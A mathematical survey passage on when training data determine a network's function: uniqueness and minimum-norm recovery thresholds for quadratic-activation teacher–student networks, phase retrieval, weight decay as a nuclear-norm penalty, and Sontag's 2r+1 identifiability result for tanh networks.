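Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová (2020), in *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions*, take Gaussian inputs and let d grow with n/d fixed. Their Theorem 3.1 covers a teacher with a single unit. If n/d is at most 2, the probability that some other PSD matrix fits the data tends to one. If n/d is above 2, the probability that the teacher is the only PSD matrix that fits has a positive limit, but the theorem does not establish that this limit is one. The threshold of 2d examples is much lower than the d(d + 1)/2 that a full-rank teacher requires.

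Their proof has four steps:

1. Since A* has rank one, M has at most one negative eigenvalue. If it has none, any d independent inputs force M = 0.
2. Otherwise, let v be the eigenvector of the negative eigenvalue, and flip the sign of each input where necessary so that v · xₖ is positive. This does not change any label. The equations xₖᵀMxₖ = 0 then place all the inputs on the surface of one elliptical cone around v.
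3. None of the flipped inputs can therefore lie in the interior of the convex cone that they generate together.
4. By a 1967 theorem of Cover and Efron on random cones, nearly all of n random vectors lie on the edges of the cone they generate when n is below 2d, but only about 2d of them do when n is larger.

This argument is incomplete on both sides of the threshold. Below 2d, it shows that the inputs satisfy a necessary condition for a wrong interpolator, but the condition is not sufficient, because points on the edges of a convex cone need not lie on a common elliptical cone. Above 2d, v depends on the wrong interpolator, so each candidate has its own pattern of sign flips. Step 4 covers only a typical pattern, but uniqueness requires that no pattern places the inputs on an elliptical cone.

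For a teacher with more units, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues give a formula based on counting, which they describe as nonrigorous. A zero teacher needs d examples instead of d(d + 1)/2, as if positivity had removed the d(d − 1)/2 off-diagonal entries from the unknowns. Applying the same rule to the block R removes (d − m*)(d − m* − 1)/2 unknowns, which leaves

d(m* + 1) − m*(m* + 1)/2

For m* = 1 this is 2d − 1, in line with the theorem.

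They tested the formula with gradient descent at d = 4, 8 and 16 and a range of teacher widths. They also proved that, with at least d student units, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) from a random start reaches zero training error with probability one, so any failure to find the teacher means that training has ended at a wrong interpolator. To estimate the threshold, they measured how long the population risk took to fall to 10⁻⁵ and extrapolated to the value of n/d at which this time becomes infinite. They report that the results match the formula. For one teacher unit they also ran d = 32:

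| d | Estimated threshold n/d | 95% interval | Formula, 2 − 1/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 to 1.9 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 1.4 to 2.2 | 1.88 |
| 16 | 2.2 | 2.0 to 2.5 | 1.94 |
| 32 | 2.4 | 2.0 to 2.8 | 1.97 |

The estimates keep rising with d and exceed the formula's value, though the intervals are wide. Runs near the threshold are hard to measure because the successful ones converge slowly. When gradient descent finds the teacher, the student's surplus eigenvalues shrink towards zero only like 1/t and the error like 1/t², where t is the training time, whereas the training error falls exponentially when it ends at a wrong interpolator.

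These experiments measure when gradient descent finds the teacher. This can happen while other interpolators still exist, so the threshold can be lower than the one for uniqueness. The amount of data needed to find the teacher also depends heavily on the method. For the same one-unit teacher, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues cite 1.13d examples for the approximate message passing algorithm and about 7d for gradient descent on a student that is not overparameterised.

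### Teachers whose width grows with the dimension

Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *The Nuclear Route*, let the teacher's width grow in proportion to the dimension, m* = κ*d, and the number of examples in proportion to d². For κ* below 1 and noiseless labels, they find that the interpolators shrink to the teacher alone at

n/d² = (1 + 2κ* − κ*²)/4

When κ* is at least 1, the value is ½, which agrees with d(d + 1)/2 divided by d² for large d. The analysis uses centred squares, as Martin and colleagues do, so each example measures M through xxᵀ − I instead of xxᵀ, where I is the identity matrix.

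A count of directions also leads to this formula:

1. Replace each matrix xₖxₖᵀ − I with a symmetric matrix of independent Gaussian entries. The n fitting equations then confine M to a random subspace.
2. The directions that positivity allows, those with R PSD, form a convex cone. Amelunxen, Lotz, McCoy and Tropp proved in 2014 that a random subspace cut out by n equations very probably meets such a cone only at zero when n is well above a number called the cone's statistical dimension, and very probably meets it elsewhere when n is well below. The statistical dimension is the average squared length that a standard Gaussian matrix keeps when we project it onto the cone.
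3. The entries of P and Q are unrestricted, so the projection keeps them all, and they contribute their full number, m*(m* + 1)/2 + m*(d − m*).
4. Projecting a symmetric matrix onto the PSD matrices keeps its positive eigenvalues and replaces the negative ones with zero. A Gaussian matrix is as likely to be G as −G, so on average this keeps half of the squared length. R has (d − m*)(d − m* + 1)/2 free entries and contributes half that number.

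Dividing the total by d² and letting d grow gives κ* − κ*²/2 + (1 − κ*)²/4, which equals (1 + 2κ* − κ*²)/4.

With Gaussian matrices in place of xxᵀ − I, a theorem justifies the count. The replacement is harder to justify. Erba and colleagues cite results showing that it does not affect the training loss or the test error in the limit, but they use those results for a loss with a penalty on the weights. Their main theorem, which describes the global minimisers, also assumes positive weight decay. To obtain the uniqueness threshold, they set the weight decay to zero in the theorem's equations and look for the smallest n/d² consistent with a single minimum. They describe this extension as heuristic.

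Martin and colleagues derive the same threshold by analysing gradient flow, again with some unproved simplifications. They also tested it fairly directly, using noisy labels, no weight decay, a teacher of width 0.5d and a student of width 0.7d. Below the predicted threshold, the final error depended on the size of the initial weights, as one would expect if there were many solutions, but above it this dependence disappeared.

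For d = 100, the two formulas and the span condition compare as follows:

| Teacher units m* | 2020 formula | 2025 formula | Span condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,045 | 2,975 | 5,050 |
| 20 | 1,890 | 3,400 | 5,050 |
| 50 | 3,825 | 4,375 | 5,050 |
| 80 | 4,860 | 4,900 | 5,050 |

The two counts differ only in how much of R they include. When m* = 20, both include all 1,810 free entries in the blocks P and Q. R has 3,240 free entries, of which the 2025 count includes half, or 1,620, while the 2020 formula includes only the 80 on the diagonal. The exact 2025 count is therefore 3,430, which differs from the value given by the formula in κ* because that formula drops terms of order d. If R contributed nothing, the count would be about m*d − m*²/2, which Martin and colleagues find is the threshold for a student exactly as wide as its teacher.

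Erba and colleagues conclude that the 2020 formula is wrong when m* grows in proportion to d, because for narrow teachers it gives a number below d²/4, the number of random labels that a wide quadratic student can fit. For d = 100 and twenty teacher units, the formula gives 1,890, while d²/4 is 2,500. However, the two numbers apply to different kinds of network, because Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, unlike Erba and colleagues, do not subtract the average from their squares.

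### Why subtracting the average matters

With centred squares, the student computes xᵀAx − tr A, where the trace tr A is the sum of the diagonal entries of A. If some nonzero PSD matrix B satisfies xₖᵀBxₖ = tr B at every training input, then adding tB to A* leaves every training output unchanged, for any t ≥ 0 and any teacher. The population risk on Gaussian inputs is then 2t² times the sum of the squared entries of B, which grows without limit as t increases. With plain squares, the risk of a student that fits the data is bounded once the inputs span the space, because the labels then bound the trace of A.

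Such a B exists when all the training inputs lie on the ellipsoid xᵀBx = tr B, which extends to infinity in some directions if B has zero eigenvalues. For example, if every input has length √d, then B = I works, and centred networks have wrong interpolators at any sample size.

Gaussian inputs vary in length, but they still lie on a common ellipsoid if there are few enough of them. In this ellipsoid-fitting problem, the critical number of points is about d²/4, which Maillard and Bandeira proved in 2023 for an approximate version. This is half the number of free entries in B, for the reason given in step 4 of the count. With centred squares, then, even a teacher with a single unit needs about d²/4 examples before it is the only interpolator. Erba and colleagues find the same threshold when label noise overwhelms the teacher's signal.

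Plain squares behave differently because they nearly fix the trace of A. Averaging the fitting equations xₖᵀMxₖ = 0 over the training set gives ⟨M, S/n⟩ = 0, where S is the sum of the matrices xₖxₖᵀ. For Gaussian inputs, S/n approaches the identity matrix as n/d grows, so the trace of M must be close to zero. Writing ‖M‖ for the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M, we have

|tr M| ≤ ‖S/n − I‖ · ‖M‖

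and ‖S/n − I‖ is typically about √(d(d + 1)/n). For d = 100 and n = 3,400 this is about 1.7. For comparison, the trace of the 100-by-100 identity matrix is 10 times its norm, so a perturbation like the identity is far outside the limit.

This single restriction has a large effect because R is PSD and so has a nonnegative trace. If R has many positive eigenvalues, P must have a large negative trace to cancel them. We can repeat the count with the added requirement tr M = 0. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the eigenvalues of a Gaussian matrix of the size of R. In place of half the entries of R, the count now includes the smallest value, over all numbers τ, of

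m*τ² + average of [max(λ₁ − τ, 0)² + max(λ₂ − τ, 0)² + …]

At τ = 0 this equals the old contribution. For d = 100 and m* = 20, the best τ reduces it from 1,620 to about 760, and the total falls from about 3,400 to about 2,600. This derivation again replaces the measurement matrices with Gaussian ones, so it is not a proof. It suggests that the 2025 formula is too high for plain squares, and that the 2020 formula, at 1,890, is too low even for the networks it was meant for. The new total is also the minimum-norm recovery threshold for centred squares, because the sum of a student's squared weights is the trace of A.

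Rigorous results support the distinction. *Low rank matrix recovery from Clifford orbits* (2016) reviews a theorem that covers plain squares of Gaussian inputs. With high probability, a constant times m*d examples are enough to make a PSD matrix of rank m* the only PSD matrix that fits the data. For a fixed m* and large d, this is far below d²/4. Martin and colleagues note that their threshold does not approach 2d as the teacher becomes very narrow, and they suggest that the problem has different regimes depending on how m* grows with d. Centring the squares is enough to explain the discrepancy.

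### Phase retrieval: 2d or 3d?

A teacher with one squared unit produces labels (w* · x)². Recovering the teacher means finding w*, up to sign, from its squared projections. This is the real-valued form of phase retrieval, a problem that arises in imaging when a detector records a wave's intensity but not its phase.

PhaseLift, a standard method, solves for the matrix w*w*ᵀ instead of the vector w*. It chooses the matrix with the smallest trace among the PSD matrices that fit the data, as *Exploiting the structure effectively and efficiently in low rank matrix recovery* (2018) explains. Demanet and Hand later showed that minimising the trace is unnecessary with order d log d random measurements, because the true matrix is then the only PSD matrix that fits. *Rank-One Measurements of Low-Rank PSD Matrices Have Small Feasible Sets* (2020) restates a theorem by Candès and Li that reduces the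 requirement to a constant times d. These results confirm that the uniqueness threshold for one teacher unit is of order d, but they do not determine the constant.

Abbasi, Salehi and Hassibi (2019), in *Universality in Learning from Linear Measurements*, find that PhaseLift needs 3d measurements to recover one unit and 3m*d to recover a PSD matrix of low rank m*, and that these numbers are also sufficient. When PhaseLift fails, some PSD matrix other than the teacher's fits all the data and has a trace no larger than the teacher's. The teacher is then not the only interpolator, so uniqueness also requires at least 3d examples. But according to Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, the teacher is the only interpolator with positive probability as soon as n exceeds 2d. The two results contradict each other between 2d and 3d, and no difference in set-up reconciles them, since both use plain squares.

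The figure of 3d has more support than the threshold of 2d, which depends on a proof with gaps. PhaseLift fails when some allowed M has tr M ≤ 0, and the count for this condition is the same as for tr M = 0. If m* is small and d is large, the best τ is close to the largest eigenvalue of the Gaussian matrix, about √(2d). The terms max(λᵢ − τ, 0)² are then negligible, and m*τ² is about 2m*d. Adding about m*d for P and Q gives 3m*d. Erba and colleagues obtain the same value for the minimum-norm interpolator of a very narrow teacher by a separate calculation.

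The simulations cannot settle the matter, because the count approaches 3d very slowly. For one teacher unit it is only about 1.8d at d = 16 and 2.0d at d = 32, close to the 2020 formula at both sizes. Also, 3d is not necessarily the exact uniqueness threshold for plain squares. When n is only a few times d, S/n is not close to the identity, so the data no longer determine the trace. Interpolators with a larger trace than the teacher's may therefore still exist when n is just large enough for PhaseLift to succeed.

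## Which solution training selects in quadratic networks, and what width changes

Below the uniqueness threshold a quadratic student has many interpolators, and training returns one of them. Let the teacher compute x₁², and let the training inputs be (1, 1) and (2, 1), with labels 1 and 4. The quadratic forms that fit both examples are

(1 + t)x₁² − 3t x₁x₂ + 2t x₂²

and they are PSD for every t between 0 and 8. At t = 0 the form is the teacher's. At t = 8 it is (3x₁ − 4x₂)², which also needs only one hidden unit. Where a student ends up in this range can depend on its width, on any penalty on its weights and on its initial weights. But training must first reach zero error, and that is not obvious, because the training error is convex in the form matrix A but not in the weights W.

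### Why wide students do not get stuck

*Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks* (Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee, 2017) showed that wide quadratic networks have no bad local minima for squared error, whatever the training data. *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation* (Du and Lee, 2018) extended this to any smooth convex loss with weight decay. If all output weights are one and m is at least d, every local minimum is global. At every other stationary point, the loss curves downwards in some direction, so gradient descent from a random start does not converge to it.

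A short argument explains the result. Let G be the gradient of the loss, including any weight decay, with respect to A.

1. If W has rank d, a stationary point must have G = 0. By convexity, A then minimises the loss over all symmetric matrices.
2. If W has lower rank, some rotation of the hidden layer leaves one unit with all its weights at zero. The rotation does not change A.
3. Giving this idle unit the small weights εv adds ε²vvᵀ to A and changes the loss by about ε²vᵀGv. At a local minimum this cannot be negative for any v, so G is PSD.
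4. By convexity, the loss at any other PSD matrix B is at least the loss at A plus ⟨G, B⟩ − ⟨G, A⟩. The first product is nonnegative because both matrices are PSD, and the second is zero because W is stationary. No B does better than A.

Du and Lee also show that, for students with fewer than d units, every local minimum is global with probability one if m(m + 1)/2 exceeds n and the loss includes a tiny random penalty on A. For 1,000 examples, this requires 45 units, regardless of d. But the student's function then has more free parameters than there are examples, so the result concerns fitting the data and does not imply recovery of the true function.

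Training the output weights as well can bring back bad minima. Suppose the teacher computes −x₁², and the student has positive output weights and zero incoming weights, so it outputs zero everywhere. Any small change to the student's weights leaves the output weights positive, so it can only raise the outputs. Since the labels are zero or negative, this is a local minimum at every width. Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks*, prove that such minima can exist in very wide networks. For squared units with m at least d, the bad minima all lie in a set of weights that has volume zero and depends only on the architecture. Gradient descent can still reach a set of volume zero from a starting region of positive volume, as it does in this example.

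### The energy barrier

For full-rank teachers, Gamarnik and colleagues add a guarantee about speed, provided that training starts at a low enough error. They prove that every W of rank below d has population risk at least

min{μ₄ − μ₂², 2μ₂²} · σ_min(W*)⁴

They call this an energy barrier. It equals their lower bound for the worst interpolators, whose form matrices also have a zero eigenvalue. They also prove that some rank-deficient W has risk at most max{μ₄, 3μ₂²} · σ_min(W*)⁴, so the lower bound is correct up to a constant. For the teacher x₁² + x₂² and standard Gaussian inputs, the lower bound is 2 and the upper bound is 3. The best one-unit student computes (4/3)x₁², up to rotation, with risk 8/3.

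A similar barrier, about half as high, holds for the training error when there are enough examples. It cannot exist below d(d + 1)/2 examples, because a full-rank teacher then always has a rank-deficient interpolator. The proof needs far more examples than that, and for a teacher whose weight vectors are the coordinate vectors, its probability bound becomes useful only above about d¹⁰.

A student that starts below the barrier and never increases its training error keeps rank d, so every stationary point it can reach is a global minimum, by step 1 above. Gamarnik and colleagues deduce that gradient descent gets within ε of stationarity in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. Their proof that the resulting form matrix is also close to the teacher's requires more than d¹⁸ examples.

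If the teacher is wide and random, the student can start below the barrier without knowing the teacher. Suppose the teacher's m units have independent weights with mean zero and variance one, and the student starts at W₀ᵀW₀ = mI. Each entry of A* − mI is typically of order √m, so the squares of its d² entries sum to about md². The barrier is of order m², because σ_min(W*)² is close to m. The starting error is therefore below the barrier once m exceeds a constant times d². For d = 100, both the teacher and the student need some multiple of 10,000 units. Du and Lee's theorem requires only 100 student units and no special start, but it does not bound the training time or cover points that are only nearly stationary.

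### What weight decay penalises

Weight decay adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. For a quadratic network, this sum is tr(WᵀW) = tr A. In the example with inputs (1, 1) and (2, 1), the interpolators have trace 1 + 3t. The teacher has the smallest trace, 1, and (3x₁ − 4x₂)² has the largest, 25. Training with very weak weight decay therefore recovers the teacher from two examples, although it takes three to make the teacher the only interpolator.

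If the teacher had been (3x₁ − 4x₂)², the labels would have been the same, and weight decay would still have returned x₁². No selection rule can recover both teachers from the same data, so results about recovery by weight decay usually fix the teacher first and then draw the inputs at random.

As λ tends to zero, the penalised solution approaches the minimum-norm interpolator. Any interpolator B has zero training error, so its total loss is λ tr B. The penalised minimiser has a total loss no larger than λ tr B, so its trace is at most tr B and its training error is at most λ tr B, which tends to zero with λ. Since this holds for every interpolator B, the limit is an interpolator with the smallest possible trace.

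The trace of a PSD matrix is the sum of its eigenvalues, also called its nuclear norm. Reducing any eigenvalue by a given amount lowers the penalty equally, however small the eigenvalue already is, so weak directions tend to disappear. A penalty on the squared eigenvalues would weaken near zero and leave them small but positive. Martin and colleagues find that, with unlimited data and enough units in the student, each eigenvalue of the student equals the teacher's eigenvalue minus λ in their scaling, or zero if the teacher's is below λ. This is why weight decay favours functions that a narrow network could compute.

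Choosing the minimum-norm interpolator does not help recover a full-rank teacher. If the span condition fails, A* + tM and A* − tM both fit the data for some nonzero M and every small t, and at least one of them has a trace no larger than the teacher's. So the teacher is the unique minimum-norm interpolator only if no other interpolator exists.

### How many examples weight decay needs

Du and Lee show that if the inputs have length at most b and the student's squared weights sum to at most M², the gap between test and training loss is at most of order M²b²√(log d/n), whatever the width. Erba and colleagues derive an exact limit for the test error instead of an upper bound. As before, they use centred squares and Gaussian inputs, and let d grow with m*/d and n/d² fixed. Their Theorem 1 states that, for any fixed positive weight decay and any student with at least d units, every global minimiser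 of the penalised loss has the same limiting test error, which one finds by solving two equations in two unknowns. The equations depend on the teacher only through the distribution of its eigenvalues, and they also predict the singular values of the trained weight matrix.

Once the student's width m reaches d, the student can produce every PSD matrix A, and both the training error and the penalty depend only on A. A student with a million units therefore solves the same problem as one with d units, provided that the weight decay is adjusted for the factor 1/√m by which Erba and colleagues scale the output.

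The proof rewrites training as a convex problem in A, replaces the matrices xxᵀ − I with symmetric Gaussian matrices, and then constructs an approximate message passing algorithm. The algorithm's fixed point is the minimiser, and its errors can be tracked exactly in the limit of large d. The predictions also hold well at moderate sizes. At d = 300, with a teacher of width 0.2d and sixteen random draws of teacher and data, the test error of gradient descent closely matched the prediction. A convex solver applied to A agreed with the theory at d = 50 and d = 100, and the singular values matched at d = 400.

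Letting the weight decay go to zero gives the minimum-norm recovery threshold, the number of examples above which the minimum-norm interpolator is the teacher. Write κ* for m*/d, and let x follow the semicircle distribution, with density √(4 − x²)/(2π) between −2 and 2. This is the limiting distribution of the eigenvalues of a large symmetric Gaussian matrix, suitably scaled. For κ* below 1, first choose h so that

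average of max(x − h, 0) = hκ*/(1 − κ*)

The threshold is then

n/d² = κ* − κ*²/2 + ½(1 − κ*)² · average of x · max(x − h, 0)

For d = 100 and m* = 20, h is about 0.657 and the last average is about 0.236. The threshold is therefore (0.180 + 0.320 × 0.236)d² ≈ 0.2556d², or about 2,560 examples. The uniqueness threshold for the same teacher is 3,400. Between about 2,560 and 3,400 examples, wrong interpolators exist, but weak weight decay avoids them. Other teacher widths compare as follows, again for d = 100.

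| Teacher units m* | Minimum-norm recovery | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,580 | 2,975 |
| 20 | 2,560 | 3,400 |
| 50 | 4,220 | 4,375 |
| 80 | 4,890 | 4,900 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

With centred squares, weight decay reduces the number of examples needed by almost half for a teacher with ten units and by almost nothing for one with eighty. With plain squares, the labels alone nearly determine the trace, so weight decay adds much less.

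For very narrow teachers, the recovery threshold approaches 3m*d examples, whereas uniqueness with centred squares still requires about d²/4 examples. Erba and colleagues also give the whole error curve in this limit. Up to m*d/2 examples, the minimum-norm interpolator does no better than a student that always outputs zero. The error then falls continuously, to 31% of its initial value at 2m*d examples and to zero at 3m*d. The factor of 3 is accurate only for extremely narrow teachers. The formula gives a threshold of 2.3m*d when m* is one hundredth of d, and 1.6m*d when it is one tenth.

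The threshold is slightly less firmly established than Theorem 1, which assumes positive weight decay. Erba and colleagues derive the threshold by expanding the theorem's equations near zero error and guessing how the unknowns scale. It agrees with earlier work on recovering matrices by minimising the nuclear norm, and with the count of directions that included the trace.

### Students with fewer than d units

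A student with m* units can represent the teacher, and with unlimited Gaussian data, training also finds it. *On the Impact of Overparameterization*, an earlier paper by Martin, Bach and Biroli, who also wrote the 2026 paper, proves that gradient flow on the population risk recovers the teacher with probability one whenever m is at least the smaller of m* and d. A narrower student learns the teacher's m largest eigenvalues, each increased by the sum of the remaining eigenvalues divided by m + 2. For the teacher x₁² + x₂² and a one-unit student, this gives an eigenvalue of 1 + 1/3, which matches the best rank-deficient student found earlier. Arjevani and colleagues warn against generalising from Gaussian inputs, because for most other input distributions the risk has many more stationary points, in general exponentially many.

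With limited data, the 2026 paper by Martin and colleagues finds that wider networks need more examples, but only up to a certain width. Its formulas give these thresholds for d = 100 and twenty teacher units.

| Student units m | Uniqueness near the teacher | Recovery with vanishing weight decay | Recovery without weight decay (conjectured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 25 | 2,400 | 2,280 | 2,190 |
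| 30 | 2,800 | 2,470 | 2,550 |
| 40 | 3,230 | 2,550 | 3,200 |
| 60 or more | 3,400 | 2,560 | 3,400 |

The first column of thresholds needs a qualification when m is below d, because Martin and colleagues infer uniqueness from the curvature of the loss where training ends. That curvature shows only whether other interpolators lie nearby. In the example at the start of this section, a student with one unit can fit the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 1) only with the functions x₁² and (3x₁ − 4x₂)². Neither function has another interpolator nearby, but the solution is not unique. A student with two units can also fit these inputs with any weighted average of the two functions.

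The earlier count of directions explains why the uniqueness threshold levels off. The block R of M, which covers the directions that the teacher ignores, must be PSD. A student with m units can also give it rank at most m − m*, so projecting a Gaussian matrix onto the allowed blocks keeps only its m − m* largest positive eigenvalues. In the example R is an 80-by-80 matrix, and about 40 of its eigenvalues are positive. With 40 units more than the teacher, the student can use them all, and further units change nothing. In general this happens at

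m/d = (1 + m*/d)/2

which is 60 units here. With vanishing weight decay, only the eigenvalues above a positive cutoff count. There are about 24 of these, so the recovery threshold levels off at about 44 units.

Most of this is a derivation in the style of statistical physics. Martin and colleagues replace the matrices xxᵀ − I with Gaussian ones and derive equations for gradient flow as d grows. They then assume that late in training the student no longer depends on its early history. Under this assumption, one gets the final form matrix by adding symmetric Gaussian noise to the teacher's matrix, subtracting a fixed amount from every eigenvalue, and keeping the m largest that remain positive. The amount of noise depends on the final error, so one has to solve for both together.

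For m at least d, the resulting equations agree with the theorem of Erba and colleagues. That theorem also describes the global minimisers of narrower students, as long as m is at least the rank of the best PSD matrix. No theorem covers still narrower students, but Martin and colleagues find evidence that gradient flow reaches a global minimum there too, by analysing training with added random noise and letting the noise go to zero. Their simulations at d = 100 match the predictions closely even for a student of width 0.35d and a teacher of width 0.3d, where they had most reason to doubt the assumption. Training is slower in this regime. In the limit of large d, the squared distance to the final solution shrinks like 1/t, compared with 1/t³ for wider students.

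### Training without weight decay

Without weight decay, nothing favours a small trace, and below the uniqueness threshold the student's final function depends on its initial weights. In the earlier example with teacher x₁² + x₂² and inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the interpolators are x₁² + 2cx₁x₂ + x₂² with c between −1 and 1. The student's output on the first input depends only on the length of the first column of W, and its output on the second input only on the length of the second column, so gradient flow changes the columns' lengths but not their directions. The final c is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two initial columns. With many hidden units, two random columns are nearly perpendicular, so a wide student ends close to the teacher even though the data do not determine c.

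The size of the initial weights also affects which solution training selects. Martin and colleagues saw this with both noiseless and noisy labels when they trained from Gaussian weights of several variances. For intuition, the one-unit student in the earlier example finds the teacher if its weights start near (1, 0), but ends near (3, −4) if they start there.

Martin and colleagues conjecture from simulations that gradient flow without weight decay recovers the teacher once n exceeds the smaller of two numbers. The first is the uniqueness threshold for a student of that width, and the second is md − m²/2, which for large d is the number of free parameters in a PSD matrix of rank m. The second number is smaller for slightly overparameterised students, so they should recover the teacher while other interpolators still exist nearby. With 25 units, the conjectured threshold is 2,190 examples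 without weight decay, compared with 2,280 with it. With 60 units, the threshold is far lower with weight decay.

To test the formula, they measured the final error at many values of n/d² and found where its logarithm falls most steeply. If the error falls to zero as a power of the distance to the threshold, this slope diverges there, so a sharp dip in the slope marks the threshold even though the measured error never quite vanishes. The dips lay close to the conjectured values over a wide range of student and teacher widths.

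The formula does not contain the size of the initial weights, even though the error depends strongly on it. Martin and colleagues cite earlier work that found gradient descent on such factorised matrices to be biased towards solutions with a small nuclear norm. If tiny initial weights led a wide student to the minimum-norm interpolator, it would recover a twenty-unit teacher from about 2,560 examples instead of 3,400. The conjecture could then hold only for initial weights of ordinary size. *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations* (2017) had already proved a generalisation bound for a student with d units and a narrower teacher, the first such bound for this problem.

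### Attention layers

A product of two weight matrices also appears in attention, the part of a language model that sets how strongly each token (a word or piece of a word) draws on the others. An attention layer scores a pair of tokens x and y by xᵀQKᵀy, where Q and K are the trained query and key matrices, so QKᵀ plays the role of A. Among all pairs Q and K with a given product, the smallest sum of squared weights is twice the product's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values). Weight decay on Q and K therefore acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on QKᵀ. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025) cites work that establishes this link and the resulting preference for low rank.

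*Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models* (Boncoraglio et al., 2025) shows that a simplified attention model, which is linear with one layer, one token and Q equal to K, is mathematically equivalent to a wide quadratic network. The paper extends the analysis to more layers and tokens, but for the best possible estimator, not the one that weight decay selects. The recovery thresholds above therefore do not transfer directly to trained attention layers, although the explanation for low rank does.

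Even the low-rank effect depends on how one chooses among solutions. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) studies a Bayesian version with Gaussian priors on the entries of Q and K. When Q and K have many more columns than the tokens have dimensions, the effective penalty on QKᵀ is close to the sum of its squared entries, which does not favour low rank. The penalty behaves like the nuclear norm only for large singular values.

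## Smooth networks such as tanh: recovery at fixed width, failure at unlimited width

At any width, d(d + 1)/2 numbers determine a quadratic student's function, and each example gives one linear equation in them. No fixed set of numbers does this for tanh students of every width, because each additional unit lets them compute new functions. At any one width, though, a tanh student has finitely many weights, and because tanh is analytic, counting dimensions can replace the linear algebra.

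### Analytic functions

A function is analytic if it equals a convergent power series near every point. Polynomials, the exponential function and tanh are analytic, but ReLU is not, because no power series around 0 equals 0 for negative x and x for positive x. Sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, so the output of a tanh network is an analytic function of its inputs and weights together.

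Two analytic functions that agree on a small ball agree everywhere. Let g be their difference, and follow a straight line out of the ball. Suppose g stays zero only up to some point on the line. All derivatives of g along the line are zero just before that point, so by continuity they are zero at the point too. The power series of g around the point therefore has only zero coefficients, so g is also zero a little further along, which is a contradiction. So g is zero on the whole line, and lines through the ball reach every point in space.

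*Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks* (Luo, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) includes a proof of the stronger fact that the zeros of an analytic function have volume zero unless the function is zero everywhere. Two tanh networks that compute different functions can therefore agree only on a set of volume zero, such as a curve in the plane. This means a tanh network cannot produce the narrow ReLU bump described earlier, which is exactly zero outside a slab.

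Finitely many training inputs can still all lie in such a thin set. Let d = 1, and let a student a·tanh(wx) learn the teacher tanh(x). If the only training input is x = 1, every positive w gives an interpolator, with a = tanh(1)/tanh(w). A second input, x = 2, also fixes the ratio of the student's two outputs, which is

tanh(2w)/tanh(w) = 2/(1 + tanh²(w))

This ratio is different for every positive w, so w must be 1 or −1, and both settings compute the teacher's function.

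### 2r + 1 inputs distinguish all functions in the family

Sontag (2002), in *For differential equations with r parameters, 2r+1 experiments are enough for identification*, asked how many experiments are enough to determine the unknown constants in a set of differential equations, such as reaction rates in a cell. The answer, 2r+1 experiments for r constants, holds for any analytic family of functions, so it also applies to tanh networks, with the weights as the constants and the training inputs as the experiments.

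Let f(x; θ) be analytic in x and θ together, where θ consists of r numbers. Then for almost every list of 2r + 1 inputs, any two values of θ that define different functions give different outputs on at least one input in the list. The lists for which this fails have volume zero, so random inputs with a joint density avoid them with probability one.

The proof counts dimensions:

1. Two settings of the weights take 2r numbers to describe, and a list of q inputs takes qd.
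2. Fix two settings that compute different functions. Their difference is a nonzero analytic function of x, so it vanishes on a set of dimension at most d − 1. The lists on which the two settings agree throughout therefore have dimension at most q(d − 1).
3. Now let the two settings vary. The combinations of two settings and a list that fails to distinguish them have dimension at most 2r + q(d − 1).
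4. Drop the weights and keep only the lists. For sets of this kind, dropping coordinates cannot raise the dimension. The bad lists therefore have dimension at most qd + 2r − q, which is less than qd once q is at least 2r + 1.

If the teacher has the same activation as the student and no more units, some setting of the student's parameters reproduces it exactly. With 2r + 1 such inputs, every interpolator of the student's fixed width therefore equals the teacher. The same inputs work for every such teacher, even if an adversary chooses the teacher after seeing the inputs.

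If the teacher is fixed before the inputs are drawn, only the student's r weights vary in step 3, and r + 1 examples are enough. Luo and colleagues prove this for networks without biases, and the count is the same with biases.

These numbers are upper bounds. The one-unit student above has r = 2, so the theorem requires five inputs, although two were enough. Sontag also constructs families for which fewer than 2r + 1 inputs are not enough, but these use functions that oscillate forever as the parameter grows, so they do not show that tanh networks need that many.

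Analyticity is essential. Consider a single ReLU unit max(x − b, 0) whose only weight is the threshold b. For any finite list of inputs, any two different thresholds above the largest input give zero on the whole list but define different functions. Sontag gives an infinitely differentiable version of this example, so smoothness alone is not enough.

The theorem also depends on the training error being exactly zero. Two steep tanh units can imitate the ReLU bump:

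(c/2)·[tanh(t(u + h)) − tanh(t(u − h))]

where u is the position of the input along some direction. For large t this is close to c when |u| < h and close to zero outside. At a distance g beyond the edge of the slab, it is about c·exp(−2tg). With c = 1,000 and tg = 20, that is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. A student with two spare units can therefore be wrong by 1,000 inside the slab while its training error is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to detect reliably. The theorem excludes this student only because its error is not exactly zero.

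### A student with 100 units

In a network with d = 10 inputs, m = 100 hidden units and biases, each unit has ten incoming weights, a bias and an output weight, so there are r = 1,200 parameters. By Sontag's theorem, 2,401 generic examples rule out every wrong interpolator of this width for any teacher with up to 100 units. If the teacher is fixed in advance, 1,201 examples are enough.

In the other direction, 100 tanh units can fit any labels at 100 distinct points. The earlier ReLU construction carries over because, when the units are steep enough, the table of their values is close to an invertible table with 1 on and below the diagonal and −1 above it. By the capacity test, 99 examples therefore always leave at least one wrong interpolator.

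The same construction gives n + 1 units that fit any labels at n + 1 points, so no sample size guarantees recovery at every width. Polynomial activations are an exception, although they are analytic, because extra width eventually stops adding new functions.

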